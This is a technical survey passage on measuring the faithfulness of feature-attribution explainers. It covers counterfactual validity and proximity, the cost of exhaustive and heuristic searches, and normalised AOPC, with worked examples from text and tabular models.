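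AlMarri and colleagues used the resulting SHAP values to judge whether language models can describe their own behaviour. They asked each model whether a feature such as a company's profits would raise, lower or not change the predicted probability, and compared its answer with the direction of the SHAP values. The best model's answers agreed for 57.2% of features, compared with about 33% for guessing. The researchers conclude that the models cannot identify a feature's effect. A disagreement may mean that the model's description was wrong, but it may also come from replacing one column while leaving related ones, such as a company's assets and debts, at their original values.

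## Changing a feature instead of removing it

A tester can change a feature's value instead of leaving it blank. Changing a clerical worker's occupation to "sales", for example, still gives a possible worker. Researchers call the altered input a counterfactual. A removal measure tests what the model would do without the selected features, while the counterfactual evaluation by Ge and colleagues tests whether other values of those features would change the prediction.

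### Two sentences, one remainder

The main argument of Ge and colleagues against removal uses the two sentences from earlier that differ only in their last word, "good" or "bad". It has four premises:

1. The last word correctly explains both predictions.
2. Removing the last word turns both sentences into the same input.
3. The model gives that input a single label.
4. An explanation passes the test only if removal changes the label.

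With two classes, one of the two correct explanations must then fail. With three, both would pass if the remaining text got the third label, such as "neutral".

Premise 2 also covers some replacements. A mask token or a zero vector replaces both "good" and "bad" with the same thing, as does a language model that fills the gap using only the surrounding words. Of the rules for categories in the last section, only replacement with a random different category avoids this collision, because the replacement depends on the original value.

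Premise 4 applies to the decision flip ratio but not to comprehensiveness. Suppose the model assigns each label a probability of 0.95, and the remaining text has a 0.60 probability of being positive and 0.40 of being negative. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 for "good" and 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 for "bad". Both explanations get credit, but not equally, and the two scores add up to 0.90 whatever probabilities the model assigns to the remaining text.

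Premise 1 is the weakest. If the rest of the sentence is already positive, the model didn't need "good" to reach a positive label, and the failed test correctly reflects this. The word still matters in another sense, because replacing it with "bad" would have produced a negative label. A flip test therefore captures only one of these two meanings of "relied on".

It also does limited harm to comparisons between explainers. On the sentence that ends in "good", an explainer that selects the last word fails the test, but so does one that selects an irrelevant word. The test can't distinguish the two, though it doesn't rank the wrong one higher. Changing "good" to "bad" and "bad" to "good" distinguishes them, because both labels flip.

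### Validity and proximity

Let x′ be the counterfactual for an input x, f the probability of the originally predicted class and g the predicted label. Ge and colleagues define these quantities over all the inputs in a test set:

- validity = share of inputs with g(x′) ≠ g(x), higher is better
- proximity = mean of dist(x, x′), lower is better
- soft validity = mean of f(x) − f(x′), higher is better
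- C = validity / proximity, higher is better
- C_soft = soft validity / proximity, higher is better

Despite its name, proximity is a distance, and the experiments use Euclidean distance. The ratio is based on the idea that even a small change to an important feature may alter the prediction, while an unimportant feature needs a large change. C needs only the model's labels, while C_soft needs its probabilities. Measures of this kind are still standard. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) evaluates the counterfactual texts that language models write by how often the label flips and how much of the original text is kept.

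Suppose an explainer selects one word in each of four reviews. The search flips the labels of three reviews with changes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and stops without flipping the fourth after a change of 0.4. Validity is 0.75, proximity is 0.2 and C is 3.75. The failed search contributes half of the total distance. If it had stopped at 0.1, C would have been 6.0 with the same explanations and the same three flips.

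Doubling every number in the embeddings also halves the ratio C, so its values aren't comparable between models with different embeddings. C is the same for an explainer with a validity of 0.9 at a distance of 0.9 as for one with a validity of 0.1 at a distance of 0.1, even though changing the features chosen by the first flips the label far more often. Reporting validity and proximity separately shows this difference.

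Ge and colleagues designed the soft versions for two classes. With three classes, the probabilities could change from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The label would flip from the first class to the second, but soft validity would be −0.05 because the first class would also have become more probable.

### Trying every value

For categorical features, the search for a counterfactual is exhaustive:

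1. Take the features that the explainer selected for the record.
2. List every combination of values that these features can have.
3. Put one combination into the record, leave the other columns alone and run the model.
4. Stop as soon as the label changes, and return the altered record.
5. If no combination changes the label, return a random one, which counts as a failure.

When the tester can see probabilities, step 5 instead returns the combination that lowers the original class's probability the most.

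Ge and colleagues illustrate this with a record that has three columns: race, gender and age group. The model predicts that the person is a student, and the explanation is the age group, "10–16". With illustrative probabilities, the search could go like this:

| Age group | Probability of "student" | Predicted occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10–16 (original) | 0.95 | student |
| 17–24 | 0.80 | student |
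| 25–34 | 0.30 | clerk |
| 35–48 | 0.05 | manager |

The value "17–24" still produces "student", but "25–34" does not, so the search stops there and the record counts as a success. If the explainer had selected gender, and the other gender had also produced "student", the record would have counted as a failure. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features in the explanation, so exhaustive search suits short explanations whose features have few values.

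Proximity adds nothing to this test. Subtracting the one-hot vector of one category from that of another leaves a 1 in one position, a −1 in a second and 0 everywhere else. The Euclidean distance is therefore

√(1² + (−1)²) = √2 ≈ 1.414,

whichever two categories they are. In the one-feature test that Ge and colleagues ran on the income table, proximity was 1.414 for every explainer. C was then just validity divided by a constant, and it ranked the explainers exactly as validity did.

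If k categorical features change, each contributes 2 to the sum of squares, and the distance is √(2k). Proximity then depends on how many features changed, which depends partly on the order of the search. Suppose an explanation contains age group and gender, and changing the age group alone would flip the label. A search that tries this first returns a distance of √2, but one that starts by changing both features may return √4 = 2. The random choice in step 5 can also affect the score, although Ge and colleagues write that it has no effect because a failure adds 0 to validity. A failure still adds a distance to the denominator, and that distance can vary when k is above 1.

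One-hot distances also ignore the order of the age groups, so moving from "10–16" to "17–24" counts as much as moving to "35–48". The distances depend on the encoding too. If a developer drops the "sales" column, so that "sales" becomes all zeros, "sales" is 1 away from every other occupation, while the others remain √2 apart. In a mixed table, a number rescaled to run from 0 to 1 can move by at most 1, which is less than the √2 for a change of category in full one-hot encoding.

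*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts class 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. When both features equal 1, lowering x₁ to 0.88 flips the label, and so does lowering x₂ to 0.49. Proximity correctly ranks x₁ higher, because x₁ has to move by only 0.12, while x₂ has to move by 0.51. If the two features were yes-or-no columns, each could change only from 1 to 0. Both changes would flip the label at the same distance, so C would be the same for both features despite their weights of 0.45 and 0.1.

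### Searching among embeddings

Exhaustive search is slow for words and impossible for continuous numbers. Ge and colleagues therefore turn the search into an optimisation problem. Let wⱼ be the embedding of selected feature j and wⱼ′ its new value. They look for the new values that minimise

Σ ‖wⱼ − wⱼ′‖²

while changing the label. A label changes in a jump, which gives a gradient-based search nothing to follow, so they drop the requirement and minimise

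Σ ‖wⱼ − wⱼ′‖² + α · f(x′)

instead. The first term keeps the change small, and the second rewards a lower probability for the original class. The search starts from random values for the selected embeddings and follows the gradient, leaving all other features fixed.

The constant α sets the price of distance, and nothing in the new formula guarantees a flip. Suppose the selected feature is a single number with a value of 1, and the logit of the original class is twice that number, so f(x) = 0.88. The smallest change that reaches the decision boundary has a length of 1. The exact minimum of the formula lies somewhere else:

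| α | New value | Distance | Probability of the original class | C for this input | C_soft for this input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 | −0.66 | 1.66 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With α = 1, the search stops before the label flips, and with α = 10 it goes much further than necessary. As α approaches 0, C_soft approaches the length of the gradient, which is 0.21 here. At low α, C_soft therefore measures how steep the model is at the original input and can fail to detect a feature whose effect has levelled off. Using the same α for every explainer keeps the comparison consistent, but the ranking may still depend on the value chosen. Ge and colleagues do not state which α they used.

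For a neural network, the search may also miss the smallest change that flips the label. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) points out that finding this change is intractable for modern networks, and gradient searches only find some change that flips the label. A large distance can therefore mean either that the feature is unimportant or that the search missed a smaller change.

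Hsieh and colleagues had already proposed a similar test, with two measurements. One is the smallest change to the selected features that flips the label, which should be small. The other is the smallest change to all the remaining features that flips it, which should be large. Ge and colleagues state both ideas, but C uses only the first. If the search is perfect, selecting more features therefore can't worsen an explanation's score, because it adds more ways to flip the label. C only compares explanations fairly when they select the same number of features.

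### What a position could do

Suppose a model classifies reviews by adding up word scores, with 2 for "delightful", 0 for "film" and −3 for "awful". It labels the review "A delightful film" positive because the total is 2, all of it from "delightful". Removing "film" doesn't change the total. Changing "film" to "awful" lowers it to −1 and flips the label, so "film" passes the validity test just as "delightful" does. The test shows that another word in that position could change the label, even though "film" contributed nothing to the original prediction.

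Proximity is supposed to separate such cases, but it can't do so in the text model that Ge and colleagues used. They joined the embeddings of a review's words end to end and passed them to a logistic regression. The logit of the predicted class is then

z = b + v₁·w₁ + v₂·w₂ + …,

where b is a constant, wⱼ is the embedding of the word in position j and vⱼ holds the model's weights for that position. If only word j may change, the shortest change that brings z down to 0 has length z / ‖vⱼ‖. Since z is the same for the whole review, this length depends on the weights of the position and on nothing else about the word. "Film" beats "delightful" whenever its position has larger weights, even if "film" contributed exactly 0 to the logit. The relaxed formula has the same property, because z and vⱼ determine its minimum. In the experiment on film reviews, changing randomly selected words flipped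 87% of the labels, so most of the difference between explainers had to come from proximity.

The same calculation is easier to defend for a table, where position j is always the same column. Large weights on the age column mean that the model responds strongly to age, which many readers would want to know. But the weights describe the column's influence in general, while an attribution is supposed to explain how a particular worker's age affected the prediction for that worker.

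Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, put the two questions side by side. Removal asks what would happen if a word did not exist, and their own test asks what would happen if an adversary changed it. It measures the smallest change to the selected words' embeddings that flips the label. They compared explainers on 200 film-review sentences with BERT and an LSTM, and summarised each measure by the area under its curve for different numbers of selected words:

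| Explainer | BERT, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | BERT, smallest flipping change (lower is better) | LSTM, comprehensiveness | LSTM, smallest flipping change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.609 | 4.367 |
| Omission | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.595 | 4.436 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.606 | 4.500 |
| Gradient size | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.196 | 3.448 |
| Repeated gradient steps | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.229 | 3.420 |
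| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.853 | 0.162 | 5.394 |

For the LSTM, ranking words by gradient size is barely better than random on comprehensiveness but second best on the smallest change that flips the label. The last formula explains much of this difference. Near the original input, a network behaves roughly like a linear model, so the change needed to flip its label is roughly the logit divided by the length of the gradient. Ranking by gradient size therefore comes close to repeating the test's calculation. The best method on this test, which Yin and colleagues designed, comes even closer because it takes several gradient steps and scores each word by how far its embedding moved.

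Yin and colleagues see an advantage in the adversarial question. In one review that the model rates as positive, removing the verb "hate" hardly affects the prediction, but changing it to an even more negative verb might flip the label. Explainers that select "hate" therefore score better on their test. This is useful to someone who wants to know which words make a prediction vulnerable, but it would mislead a reader who takes the selected words as the reasons for the positive rating, because "hate" was not one of them.

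One way to weaken the objection is to measure how many values flip the label, whereas validity measures only whether any value does. Mothilal and colleagues define a feature's necessity as the share of its possible values that change the prediction when everything else stays the same. If 4 of 100 words that fit in place of "film" flip the label, and 45 of 100 do for "delightful", their necessity scores are 0.04 and 0.45, while validity is 1 for both. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) applies a similar idea to hate-speech detection. A language model replaces the selected words, and the method averages over enough versions to change each word about 100 times. This brings back a weakness of averaging, since likely replacements may mean the same as the original word.

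Mothilal and colleagues approximate necessity by searching for a set number of different counterfactuals and reporting the share of that number they find. They applied this to LIME and SHAP on three financial tables, with 200 records from each. On a credit table with 20 features, changing any one of the top three features alone produced a counterfactual less than half of the time, while changing the other 17 together almost always did. They conclude that highly ranked features are often unnecessary for the prediction. However, changing 17 features offers far more ways to flip the label than changing one.

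The number of counterfactuals requested also affects the result. On a loan dataset, changing the top feature, usually the loan grade, nearly always worked when one counterfactual was requested, but the success rate fell when up to eight were requested. The grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six different counterfactuals.

### Words and workers that cannot exist

Small changes do less damage than removals in some respects. Yin and colleagues also tested a parser, a model that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Its output stayed about 95% similar to the original after they changed embeddings, compared with about 80% after they removed words.

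But when an optimiser changes a word's embedding, it usually stops somewhere between the isolated points that real words occupy. No text could produce such an input, so the model's output for it raises the same doubt as the output for a zero vector. Similarly, an embedding halfway between "clerical" and "sales" matches no real job category. Replacing the optimised embedding with that of the nearest real word would give a valid input, but if the change was small, the nearest word may be the original one.

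Such changes can also flip a model's prediction by exploiting its faults. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) requires a counterfactual image to be realistic and surrounded by similar images that also get the new label. As a practical check, it measures how many flips also occur in a retrained copy of the model. A tester could do the same for reviews or table rows, although a flip that doesn't occur in the retrained copy still happened in the model under test.

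For text, an editor model can propose real words as replacements. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, first mask the 10% of tokens that an explainer ranks highest. The editor, a second language model instructed to produce the opposite label, then fills the gaps. If the prediction doesn't flip, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. The explainer that needs the fewest masked tokens is judged the most faithful.

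Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted a text as unfamiliar if the classifier assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original sentences. For an off-the-shelf Gemma model and tokens chosen by Kernel SHAP, 81.4% of the texts were unfamiliar after deletion and 98.5% after replacement with a mask symbol, compared with between 1.7% and 6.4% for the three editors. This advantage disappeared after they fine-tuned Gemma for the task, when at most 2.3% of the texts were unfamiliar with any method.

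Using an editor does not solve the problem of positions, since the editor can replace "film" with "mess" in a review. On film reviews with the fine-tuned model and one of the editors, gradient size needed 33.5% of the tokens on average, random scores 44.6% and Integrated Gradients 45.7%. Integrated Gradients may have done worse because it was approximated crudely, with only five steps, but gradient size again did well on a test that favors methods that find the positions where a change has the most effect.

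Changing one column of a table can create an impossible combination of values. If a record contains "male" and "husband" and the explanation is the sex column, the only other value contradicts "husband". Mothilal and colleagues assume for simplicity that each column can change independently, and leave the connections between columns to later work. Searching for a value that flips the label makes the problem worse than replacing values at random. Suppose nine of ten alternative values are realistic and leave the label unchanged, while the tenth creates an impossible person and flips the label. Random replacement flips the label in one draw out of ten, but a search continues until it finds the tenth value and reports a success.

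A tester can restrict the search to values that occur in the data alongside the worker's other values, but in a table with many columns there may be few such values or none. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) argues that even testers who try to produce natural changes can't guarantee that the results resemble the data the model learned from.

The gradient search also fails on tree models. The probability from a random forest or XGBoost stays constant until a value crosses a split, so the second term of the formula has a gradient of 0 almost everywhere, and the first term moves the search back to the original value. For these models, Hsieh and colleagues suggest attacks that need only the model's decisions. The exhaustive search also needs only the decisions, so it works on trees unchanged, but it requires a finite list of values.

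### Is removal a special case?

Ge and colleagues describe their method as a generalisation of removal measures, and the formulas partly support this. If the search may try only the blank, such as a zero vector, then validity equals the decision flip ratio and soft validity equals comprehensiveness. If the tester also treats proximity as a constant, C and C_soft rank explainers exactly as those two measures do.

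The method in use differs in that its exhaustive search covers only real categories, not the blank, so its results can disagree with removal in either direction. "Film" fails the removal test but passes the counterfactual one. For the opposite case, suppose a model gives "clerical" a weight of 2, "managerial" 1.8 and "sales" 1.5, and a clerical worker's other columns contribute −0.6. Her logit is 1.4. Setting the occupation to all zeros lowers it to −0.6 and flips the label, but the two other occupations give 1.2 and 0.9 and leave the label unchanged. The counterfactual result is more believable here, since no worker has an all-zero occupation.

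The continuous search includes the zero vector among its candidates, so the largest fall in probability it could find is at least as large as the fall from a zero embedding. But the search weighs the fall against the distance, so it may return a nearby vector that lowers the probability less.

The generalisation doesn't cover sufficiency. Sufficiency keeps the selected features and removes the others, whereas Ge and colleagues change only the features that the explainer selected. A counterfactual version would hold the selected features fixed and search for changes to the rest, as both Hsieh and colleagues and Mothilal and colleagues do. For the worker whose explanation selects only her occupation, the tester would have to search through combinations of values in all her other columns.

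## How the size of the search space limits the choice of measure

The search space of a measure or explainer is the set of candidates it would have to try. Trying every occupation for one worker takes a few model calls, but trying every combination of three words in a film review would take trillions. The candidates may be values for the selected features, subsets of the features, or orderings of them. These spaces grow at very different rates, so the number of model calls a measure needs depends on which one it has to search.

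### Values, subsets and orderings

The number of value combinations is the product of the number of values each selected feature can take. If an explanation selects occupation (14 categories), education level (16) and country (41), there are 14 × 16 × 41 = 9,184 combinations, including the original. A small tabular model can process these in seconds.

A word in a text has far more possible values than a typical categorical column in a table. BERT's vocabulary contains 30,522 tokens, so one token in a review has about 30,000 possible replacements. Two tokens have about 932 million combinations, and three have about 28 trillion. At 10,000 model calls per second, testing every combination would take about a day for two tokens and about 90 years for three. Ge and colleagues ran their exhaustive counterfactual search on the income table but used only the gradient search for film reviews.

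A continuous column has no finite list of values to try. Rounding creates one (ages from 17 to 90 in whole years give 74 values), but it can miss a narrow range in which the label changes. Tree models don't require rounding because their output changes only where a value crosses a split. If a random forest splits age at 40 different thresholds, trying one age from each of the 41 intervals covers every possible age.

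A tester who removes features can keep or remove each of d features, which gives 2^d subsets, or 4,096 for a table with 12 columns. Fixing the subset's size reduces this number, but there are still about 10.3 billion ways to choose 10 of 50 words. The count also depends on what the tester treats as a feature. The categorical columns of the income table become 100 one-hot columns, and treating these as separate features would create about 10³⁰ subsets, almost none of which would match a worker.

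Deletion curves remove features one after another, so the order matters. There are d! orderings of d features, or about 479 million for 12 columns. However, these orderings produce only 4,096 different records, because each record depends only on which features have been removed. Removing age and then weekly hours, for example, leaves the same record as removing weekly hours and then age.

This means an exact search takes much less computation than the number of orderings suggests, at least for measures that add up one result per step. A tester can run the model once on each subset and store the outputs. The best ordering for each subset then follows from the best orderings for the subsets with one feature fewer, without further model calls. A 19-word sentence has about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ orderings but only 524,288 subsets, so an exact search is slow but possible. That is the average length of the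 film-review sentences for which Zhou and Shah considered exhaustive search impossible. A 50-word text has about 10¹⁵ subsets, which is too many to run the model on each one.

The best ordering need not contain the best subset of every size. In the review "Not bad, really decent", "decent" might be the best single word to keep, while "not" and "bad" are the best pair. No ordering can start with "decent" and have "not" and "bad" as its first two words. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that this conflict does not arise if the best subset of each size contains the best subset of the size below. The ordering with the best insertion curve then gives the best subset at every size. A model that simply adds up its features meets this condition.

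### Averages and extremes

Scoring a finished explanation by removal doesn't require a search. Computing both comprehensiveness and sufficiency for one set of words takes three model calls: one with the full text, one without the selected words and one with only those words. The number of calls doesn't depend on the length of the text, though each call takes longer on a long text.

Averaging a measure over every possible set size takes about one model call per feature, so long prompts need many calls. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) therefore tests only five sizes, which for long contexts are the top 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of tokens. Each measure then needs only five altered inputs, but it doesn't assess how the explainer ranked the other 95% of tokens.

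Averages can also be estimated from a random sample. Møller and colleagues bound the error in estimating the area under an insertion curve from randomly chosen points. If the output lies between 0 and 1, about 185 points put the estimate within 0.1 of the true area with at least 95% probability, whether the input has 500 features or 50,000. Faithfulness Correlation and infidelity can also be estimated from samples, because they summarise results over many subsets and don't depend on finding a particular one.

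Random samples are much less useful for finding an extreme. If exactly one of the 10.3 billion ways to remove 10 of 50 words flips the label, a sample of 1,000 subsets has about a one in ten million chance of including it. The same problem affects exhaustive counterfactual tests, which check whether any combination of values flips the label, and attempts to measure how close an explanation comes to the best possible score.

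### Ways to search part of the space

Exhaustive search guarantees the best answer but works only on small inputs. Coarser features make it practical for longer texts. Zhou and Shah's software can score whole sentences, and a review with ten sentences has only 1,024 subsets. However, the explanation then no longer shows which word in a sentence mattered.

Random search draws subsets at random, scores each one and keeps the best. It doesn't use earlier scores to choose later subsets, but it is still a fairly strong baseline, because a sample of 1,000 subsets almost certainly contains one from the best 1%, however large the space is. Whether that is good enough depends on the model, since the best 1% of 10.3 billion subsets is 103 million, and some of those may score far below the best.

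Beam search builds an ordering from the top. At each step it extends every unfinished ordering by one feature and keeps only the B highest-scoring ones, where B is the beam size. The search can discard a feature that matters only in combination with another. For the earlier example, "Delightful, charming film", a different model might start at 0.40, add 0.45 if at least one adjective is present and add 0.05 for "film". The search is for the ordering with the highest total comprehensiveness over three steps.

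| Removal order | Fall after each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "film", "delightful", "charming" | 0.05, 0.05, 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "delightful", "charming", "film" | 0, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.95 |

With a beam size of 1, the search removes "film" first, because no other single removal changes the output, and it ends with a total of 0.60. With a beam size of 2, it also keeps an ordering that starts with an adjective and finds the total of 0.95.

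Local search starts from a complete subset and improves it by small changes. In the parallel version from Hase and colleagues, ten runs start from random subsets. Each run swaps a kept token for a removed one and moves to the new subset only if the score improves, and no run scores a subset that another has already tried. The method does not guarantee finding the best subset overall, because a run can use up its budget near a subset that no single swap improves.

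Gradient relaxation replaces the binary choice to keep or remove a feature with a continuous number. Møller and colleagues apply it to orderings of pixels. They draw a random number k, keep the k highest-scoring pixels and adjust the scores so that the model's output moves closer to its output for the full image. Selecting the top k pixels has no useful gradient, so they add random noise to the scores and use a smooth approximation. They train a second network this way to score the pixels of a new image without a separate search. The approach needs gradients, so it doesn't work for tree models or services that return only text. The optimum of the smooth problem may also differ from the optimum of the original one.

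### A search with 1,000 passes

Hase and colleagues compared ordinary explainers with methods that search directly for the subset with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness. They used six text-classification datasets, with 500 test inputs from each. For each dataset, they trained ten BERT models in the standard way and ten with counterfactual training, which makes damaged texts familiar to the model. They allowed each method at most 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation.

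Exhaustive search was feasible for inputs of about 10 tokens or fewer, which have at most 1,024 subsets. The *Supplement to “The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods”* used it as a reference on the 500 shortest test sentences in SST-2. On inputs this short, almost any search finds nearly the best subset. With standard training, exhaustive search reached a comprehensiveness of 56.29 points, compared with 56.28 for parallel local search, 56.11 for random search and only 52.42 for LIME.

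The differences grow with the length of the text. These are the results for models with counterfactual training, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Average document length | Sufficiency: LIME / random / parallel local (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness: LIME / random / parallel local (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 24 | 27.1 / 15.4 / 14.2 | 75.3 / 84.6 / 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 120 | −1.6 / −2.5 / −3.5 | 36.3 / 31.6 / 47.8 |
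| FEVER | 279 | 0.4 / −1.2 / −3.7 | 22.1 / 18.8 / 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 315 | −5.9 / −6.0 / −9.8 | 28.6 / 22.2 / 27.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 482 | −14.9 / −12.7 / −20.3 | 34.0 / 26.5 / 38.7 |

Across these five datasets and both kinds of training, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, even though LIME used a similar number of passes. On comprehensiveness, LIME scored higher in 7 of 10. A likely reason for the difference is that long documents repeat their evidence. A random subset is likely to contain enough evidence for the original prediction, but it rarely contains all of it, and removing only part may change little. LIME uses all its samples to estimate each word's influence, whereas random search uses only its single best draw.

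The size of the space probably explains why random search keeps up on SNLI but not on longer texts. Keeping 5% of a 24-token input means choosing 2 tokens, which gives only 276 possible subsets. For a 120-token BoolQ document, it means choosing 6 tokens, which gives about 3.7 billion.

Only parallel local search consistently beat random search. It had the best sufficiency in every comparison and the best comprehensiveness in 9 of 10, with LIME ahead on MultiRC. Gradients did not help much. The search that relaxed the choice of tokens to continuous numbers scored worse than random search in all 20 comparisons.

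The budget favors the searches more than it appears to. Each measure is an average over four proportions of tokens, and each search could spend 1,000 passes on each proportion, while one LIME ranking covers all four. When the searches had only 250 passes per proportion, they did better in 15 of 24 comparisons and LIME did better in 8. Parallel local search beat random search by a statistically significant margin in 7 comparisons and lost in one.

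Methods that use the same number of passes can also take different amounts of time. For 500 Evidence Inference documents at one proportion, LIME took 2.5 hours, random search and parallel local search took 5 hours each, and Anchors took 17 hours.

### If a search can maximise the score

Zhou and Shah call a measure solvable if a search can find the explanation with the best possible score. Their beam search finds an approximate solution when the score depends only on the ranking of the features and is a sum over steps, where step l depends only on the l highest-ranked features. The search uses this sum to score unfinished orderings and decide which to drop. Average comprehensiveness, average sufficiency and the difference between them have both properties. For measures that do not add up over steps, Zhou and Shah suggest simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse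 ordering to escape a local optimum.

The explainer that beat LIME in the comparison used a beam size of 100, but a beam size of 1 would have been enough. With a beam size of 1, the explainer reached an average comprehensiveness of 0.717, compared with 0.740 for the larger beam, and took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME.

Some measures can be solved without a search. Zhou and Shah state that omission gives the best possible decision flip ratio for the top word, because it picks the word whose removal most lowers the predicted class's probability. This is correct for two classes but not always for three. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, removing one word might change them to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, which leaves the label unchanged. Removing another might change them to 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20, which flips the label even though the first class's probability falls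 less.

A measure that a search can maximise directly is a poor way to show that an explainer such as LIME is faithful. If the measure captures faithfulness, the search makes LIME unnecessary. If it leaves something out, LIME's high score doesn't show that LIME has what is missing. When an explainer is built to maximise the measure, its high score shows mainly that the search worked.

The usual objection to optimising a measure is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people optimise it. The explainer's good result on label flips is some evidence against this. Zhou and Shah also added random noise to its rankings, because an explanation that depended on a few fragile combinations of words should lose its advantage quickly. The explainer's scores fell slightly faster than those of other explainers on two measures, but it was still the best overall after the noise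 had reordered many words.

The explainer's attributions had the second-highest correlation with human ratings of how positive each word is, after LIME's. This is weaker evidence because it assumes that the model relies on the words people consider emotional, which is what the explanation is meant to check.

#### The same score by a different route

Stronger evidence against direct optimisation comes from images. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised the insertion curve for each image separately, using masks that could fade pixels in. Their method got the highest insertion scores of all the explainers they tested. To find out how, they identified the network's internal features that supported its prediction for the original image. They switched these off one at a time, starting with the most important, until the predicted probability had halved.

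They then repeated the insertion test with those features still off. About 79% to 82% of the score remained, though it should have dropped sharply if the selected pixels had worked through the features behind the original prediction. The optimised masks could also make the network predict the target class from a black image. The selected pixels controlled the output largely through features that the network had not relied on for the original image.

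This matters less for short texts. When a tester can only keep or remove each word, a 19-word text has far fewer possible variants than an image with thousands of pixels that can each be partly visible. The search space is larger for long documents and for tests that alter embeddings gradually.

Møller and colleagues report more encouraging results for the same kind of objective. Their explanations also did well on two other image measures, which test stability under small changes to the image and how few features must be deleted to change the prediction. The explanations passed a test of whether they change when the model's parameters are randomised. The two studies can both be right, because Møller and colleagues train one network for all images, which gives it less opportunity to exploit the quirks of each image, whereas Zhang and McMillan optimise every image from scratch. But none of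 the tests by Møller and colleagues checks which internal features produced the score.

#### Solving one measure does not solve the others

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. The three-word review with the added 0.05 for "film" shows this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Removing "delightful" doesn't change the output, while removing "film" lowers it by 0.05, so "film" has the better comprehensiveness. Keeping only "delightful" gives an output of 0.85, while keeping only "film" gives 0.45, so "delightful" has the better sufficiency.

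The best orderings also differ. For average comprehensiveness, both adjectives should come first. For average sufficiency, one adjective should come first and "film" second, because a second adjective adds nothing. No explainer can therefore get the best score on both measures for this review. A search can maximise the difference between the two scores, but this gives a point of each equal weight.

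The replacement rule also changes which explanation is best, as Picard and colleagues proved for linear models. A perfect search therefore finds the best explanation for one measure and one rule, but that explanation may be the worst under a different measure or rule.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use has to determine such choices. One of their cases is the notice of principal reasons that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. If the notice lists four of twelve columns, there are only 495 possible combinations, so a lender could easily score them all. The difficult part is justifying the score.

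Zhou and Shah make the more general point that any explainer can be turned into a measure that gives it the best score, by scoring other attributions on their distance from its own. They would prefer to ask whether an explanation has practical benefits, such as helping a developer find a fault. That doesn't test faithfulness directly, since Jacovi and Goldberg showed that unfaithful highlights can also improve people's decisions. Another option is to use information that the explainer can't see, such as which feature the tester has made the model rely on. An explainer can't search for the best score on such a test because it can't calculate the score.

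### Scores relative to the best and worst possible

Searches can also help people interpret ordinary scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) studies the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). This term covers both average comprehensiveness, which perturbs the highest-ranked features first, and average sufficiency, which perturbs the lowest-ranked first. The highest and lowest AOPC that any ordering can reach depend on the model, even when the input and output are the same.

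Edin and colleagues show this with four small models. Each has four yes-or-no features, and each outputs 1 when all four are present:

| Output of the model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

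For the two additive models, the correct attributions are the weights. Ranking the features by these weights gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model looks easier to explain only because it relies mostly on one feature. The best possible score for the "or" model, 0.60, is lower than the worst possible score for the "and" model.

Their remedy is to place each score between its limits:

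normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A score of 0 then means the lowest possible AOPC and 1 means the highest, so comprehensiveness should be near 1 and sufficiency near 0. The paper's printed equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would put every score between −1 and 0, but its algorithm uses the version above.

#### How they find the limits

The exact method tries all N! orderings of N features, and Edin and colleagues use it for texts of up to 12 words. Storing the outputs for all subsets would reduce the number of model calls to 4,096 for 12 words. For longer texts, they run beam search twice, once for each limit. With a beam size of B, this takes about B × N² model calls, or 50,000 for a text of 100 words and a beam size of 5. They double the beam size until the limits stop changing.

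A beam search can only underestimate the highest AOPC and overestimate the lowest, since it might miss the most extreme orderings. If it misses the best ordering, normalised comprehensiveness will be too high. But on the short texts, a beam size of 5 ranked explainers and models almost exactly as the exact method did.

#### What changes after normalising

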